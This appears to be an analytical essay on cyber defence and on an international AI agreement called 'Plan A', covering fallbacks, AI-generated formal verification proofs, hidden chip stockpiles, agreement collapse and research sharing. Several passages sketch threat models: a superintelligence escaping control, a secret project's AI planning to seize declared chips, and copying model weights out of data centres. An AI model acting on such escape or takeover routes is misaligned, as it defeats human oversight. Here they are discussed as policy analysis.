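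Fallbacks are less useful when they share software. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of disabling each of three command networks. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 12.5 per cent chance of disabling all three. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single flaw lets the attacker disable every network, the total rises to about 21 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125). Adding a fourth network with the same software reduces the total only to about 16 per cent, while adding one with nothing in common with the others reduces it to about 11 per cent.

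The table compares these measures, and proofs that software has no memory errors, against five past attacks.

| Attack | Faster patching | Backups or manual fallbacks | Proofs against memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power cut, 2015 | Little help | Restored power within hours | Little help |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Would have stopped most of it | Would have sped up recovery | Would have stopped most of it, if they had covered Windows file sharing |
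| NotPetya, 2017 | Would have slowed its spread | Sped up Maersk's recovery | Would have slowed its spread |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Little help | A second billing system might have kept the fuel flowing | Little help |
| Viasat, 2022 | Probably little help | Kept Ukraine's army connected, by Zhora's later account | Probably little help |

Fallbacks helped, or could have helped, in all five cases. Patches and proofs helped less because several of the attackers had stolen passwords, and the Viasat attackers got in through a badly configured device. But five attacks are a small sample, and an attacker that expects a fallback will try to disable it too. The hackers who caused the 2015 power cut also interfered with the backup power supply to control rooms.

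### Software with machine-checked proofs

Formal verification removes flaws before an attacker can use them. Programmers specify exactly what a program must or must never do, then prove mathematically that every possible run meets the specification. Another program checks each step of the proof. This used to be too expensive for almost all software. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make such proofs much cheaper, partly because a model's mistakes do little harm when the checker rejects wrong proofs and the model can try again.

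In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All of them were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code for crashes by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

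The project covered 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ordinary testing might try billions of inputs, while each proof covers all of the more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, since an input can be more than 500 million bits long.

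OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs could make it write data outside the proper area of memory, the kind of error that attackers often exploit.

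The proofs do not show that these 123 libraries are secure. A test program may use only some of a library's functions, and the proofs do not cover the rest. They also apply to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, while most servers and office computers have x86 chips, which need different machine code and therefore new proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days later, presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 chip from start to finish. The two companies behind it believe it is the first such proof to be published.

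Software can also run without any error and still let an attacker in. A login page that accepts an empty password, for example, does not crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs like this rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. One of the flaws Stuxnet exploited was similar. Windows ran the attackers' code when somebody merely viewed the contents of a USB stick. This involved no memory error, so a no-crash proof would not have ruled it out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove.

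The effect on a hidden arsenal could still be large. Suppose 70 of a state's 100 exploits depend on memory errors, and its opponent installs proved software in half the places where those exploits would work. The state loses 35 exploits without the opponent having to find them or know they existed. But the state still has 65, and one of those may give it access to the most important system.

Galois, a company that does formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could free defenders from racing to patch each new flaw. That is plausible for small, critical programs, such as the software that separates a power station's controls from its office network. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used code of under 200,000 lines as one of the safer investments, and recommends other measures that can protect larger systems sooner.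 (Windows has tens of millions of lines.) Owners also have to install the proved version, so a hospital that is slow to patch will have to wait longer for the benefit.

### Leaving many chips running or dismantling them

A secret AI project gains less if everyone else also has powerful AI. This is the main argument for agreements like Plan A that leave a large amount of declared computing capacity running.

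In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the critic who wanted to destroy chips and chip factories also proposed destroying the machines that equip the factories and splitting up the teams of engineers. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

Supporters of Plan A reply that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more after dismantling than under Plan A. In their scenario, it is 2040 and talks on restarting AI development are stuck. A secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030, so its 100,000 chips can do what would have taken 1 to 10 million in 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else is close.

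Wiesner made the same argument about hidden missiles. The table applies the estimate Tom Davidson uses in Forethought, that a tenfold difference in chips makes about a fivefold difference in speed.

| Chips that open projects use for AI research | Hidden chips | Speed of the secret project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | About 125 times slower than the open projects |
| 1 million | 100,000 | About 5 times slower |
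| 100,000 | 100,000 | The same |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | About 5 times faster |

The estimate is for a rapid intelligence explosion, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The table also shows only relative speed. A hundred thousand chips can do the same amount of work in every row, and a secret project might move faster in the first row because it could copy what the open projects publish. A large declared capacity therefore protects well against a rival's military lead. It gives less protection to people who fear that any superintelligence would escape control, unless the open projects have by then built AI that can contain it.

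The critic argued persuasively that under Plan A, a secret project that built a better AI would find a world full of robots and data centres. It might use the AI to plan how to move a few per cent of the declared chips out of reach of attack, and then run the AI on them. In a world with few chips or robots, it would have to build factories first, and other governments would probably notice and bomb them. Wiesner's missiles were different, because an extra missile is no more useful when the other side has thousands. Plan A's defender did not claim to have settled the matter, and thought dismantling might turn out to be as good or better.

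Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the plan rejects a full shutdown mainly because such an agreement would be unstable. Governments would be giving up the benefits of AI indefinitely, whereas under Plan A they would continue to receive benefits for staying in.

### If the agreement collapses

Davidson objects in Forethought that the capacity that makes a small hidden project harmless also makes an open breakout more dangerous. Suppose that 1.5 million hidden chips are 0.75 per cent of the world's total when an agreement begins. If the total grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 0.0075 per cent. But if the agreement then fails, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast, by the same fivefold estimate. Large nuclear arsenals involved the same tradeoff, because they made a few extra missiles unimportant but a war far worse.

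Davidson describes two dangers besides the number of chips. A violator could adopt all the published but forbidden methods at once. And as more countries and companies acquire enough chips, more of them could start an intelligence explosion. Each may be tempted to go first because it fears another will.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran removed about two-thirds of the country's installed centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. A low limit like this gives other countries more time to respond if the agreement collapses, even if it makes each hidden centrifuge matter more.

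Collapse is likely enough to plan for. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman cites the plan's own analysis, which gives roughly a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year at a constant rate.

A reader who commented on Forethought's post thought Davidson's speeds were too high, because some steps take time however many chips a project has. An experiment that needs a week to give a result still needs a week with more chips. Suppose that a year-long explosion consists of ten months of computation and two months of unavoidable waiting. Making the computation 600 times as fast cuts the ten months to about half a day, but the two months remain, so the whole process is only about six times as fast. The reader is probably right, but the timing condition still isn't met if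 governments need three months to decide on a response and carry it out, since the explosion in this example takes only about two.

The plan's answer to Davidson is its threat of mutual destruction. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo accepts that a later race could have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. He wants governments to destroy the data centres built after the deal, so that a new race would start from roughly the same position as before the deal.

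Davidson's figures show why this might fail even if the equipment worked. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each country would also store some chips beyond the reach of the other's attack, in amounts that match its holdings before the deal. The United States would have 80 per cent of these reserves and China 8 per cent. If the United States broke the agreement and China carried out its threat, China's capacity would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, so China's threat would be less believable than the American one. A third power makes matters worse, because American forces might not be able to reach all of Europe's data centres, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

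Even if destruction succeeded, the violator might already have copied out its new model. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. For a one-terabyte model to take 20 years to copy, the connection would have to be limited to about 13 kilobits a second, slower than many home modems of the 1990s. The connection could be faster for much larger models. But these measures would not stop a researcher from remembering an important method and using it elsewhere.

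Davidson tentatively prefers to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. However, better methods leak to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. A reader of Forethought also thought research would be harder to govern than chips, since the two governments would have to agree on which discoveries were dangerous. The choice depends partly on whether governments fear a small secret project more than a sudden collapse, and the 48 per cent estimate is a reason to take collapse very seriously.

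### Sharing research and keeping capabilities equal

Plan A would also share what the open projects learn, to reduce the gain from cheating. According to 80,000 Hours, the projects would have to publish information including their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Sharing discoveries reduces what a violator could gain, most of all when the agreement lets everyone use what they share. Suppose two countries each make 50 useful discoveries a year. If both keep them secret, a country that steals all of the other's has 100 against 50. If both publish, each has 100 and there is nothing left to steal. A violator whose secret project makes two more discoveries then has 102 against 100, which is a small lead unless one of the two is as important as the Transformer. If the agreement forbids the use of 20 published discoveries,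 the violator has 102 usable discoveries and the other country has 80.

The plan would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, and the United States and China would together raise a shared limit on capability. In cyber conflict, having similar capabilities would help defenders find the flaws that an attacker's model could find. A violator would start without a lead and would have to build one in secret, using far fewer chips than the open projects have.

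Two countries with equally capable AI models can still become unequal in power if their economies grow at different rates. Astral Codex Ten imagines the American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start (1.25¹⁰), although neither side had cheated. The plan therefore limits growth as well, by confining the fastest-growing industries to zones that both sides monitor. Governments that wanted only to verify limits on AI would end up monitoring much of each other's economies.

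The country that is ahead also gives up the most under equality. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China catch up almost fully in chips and completely in methods, leaving China in a much stronger position if the agreement failed. He still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI itself more than it increases this risk, but he would like a version that preserved more of the American lead. China would have less reason to sign that version, since an enforced tie is part of what it would gain from the plan.

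Spreading capability also increases the number of governments that could break out. If each capable country has a 1 per cent chance a year of starting a race, the chance that at least one starts one in a given year is about 2 per cent with two countries and nearly 10 per cent with ten. Each would gain less by cheating, but the others would have more governments to watch.
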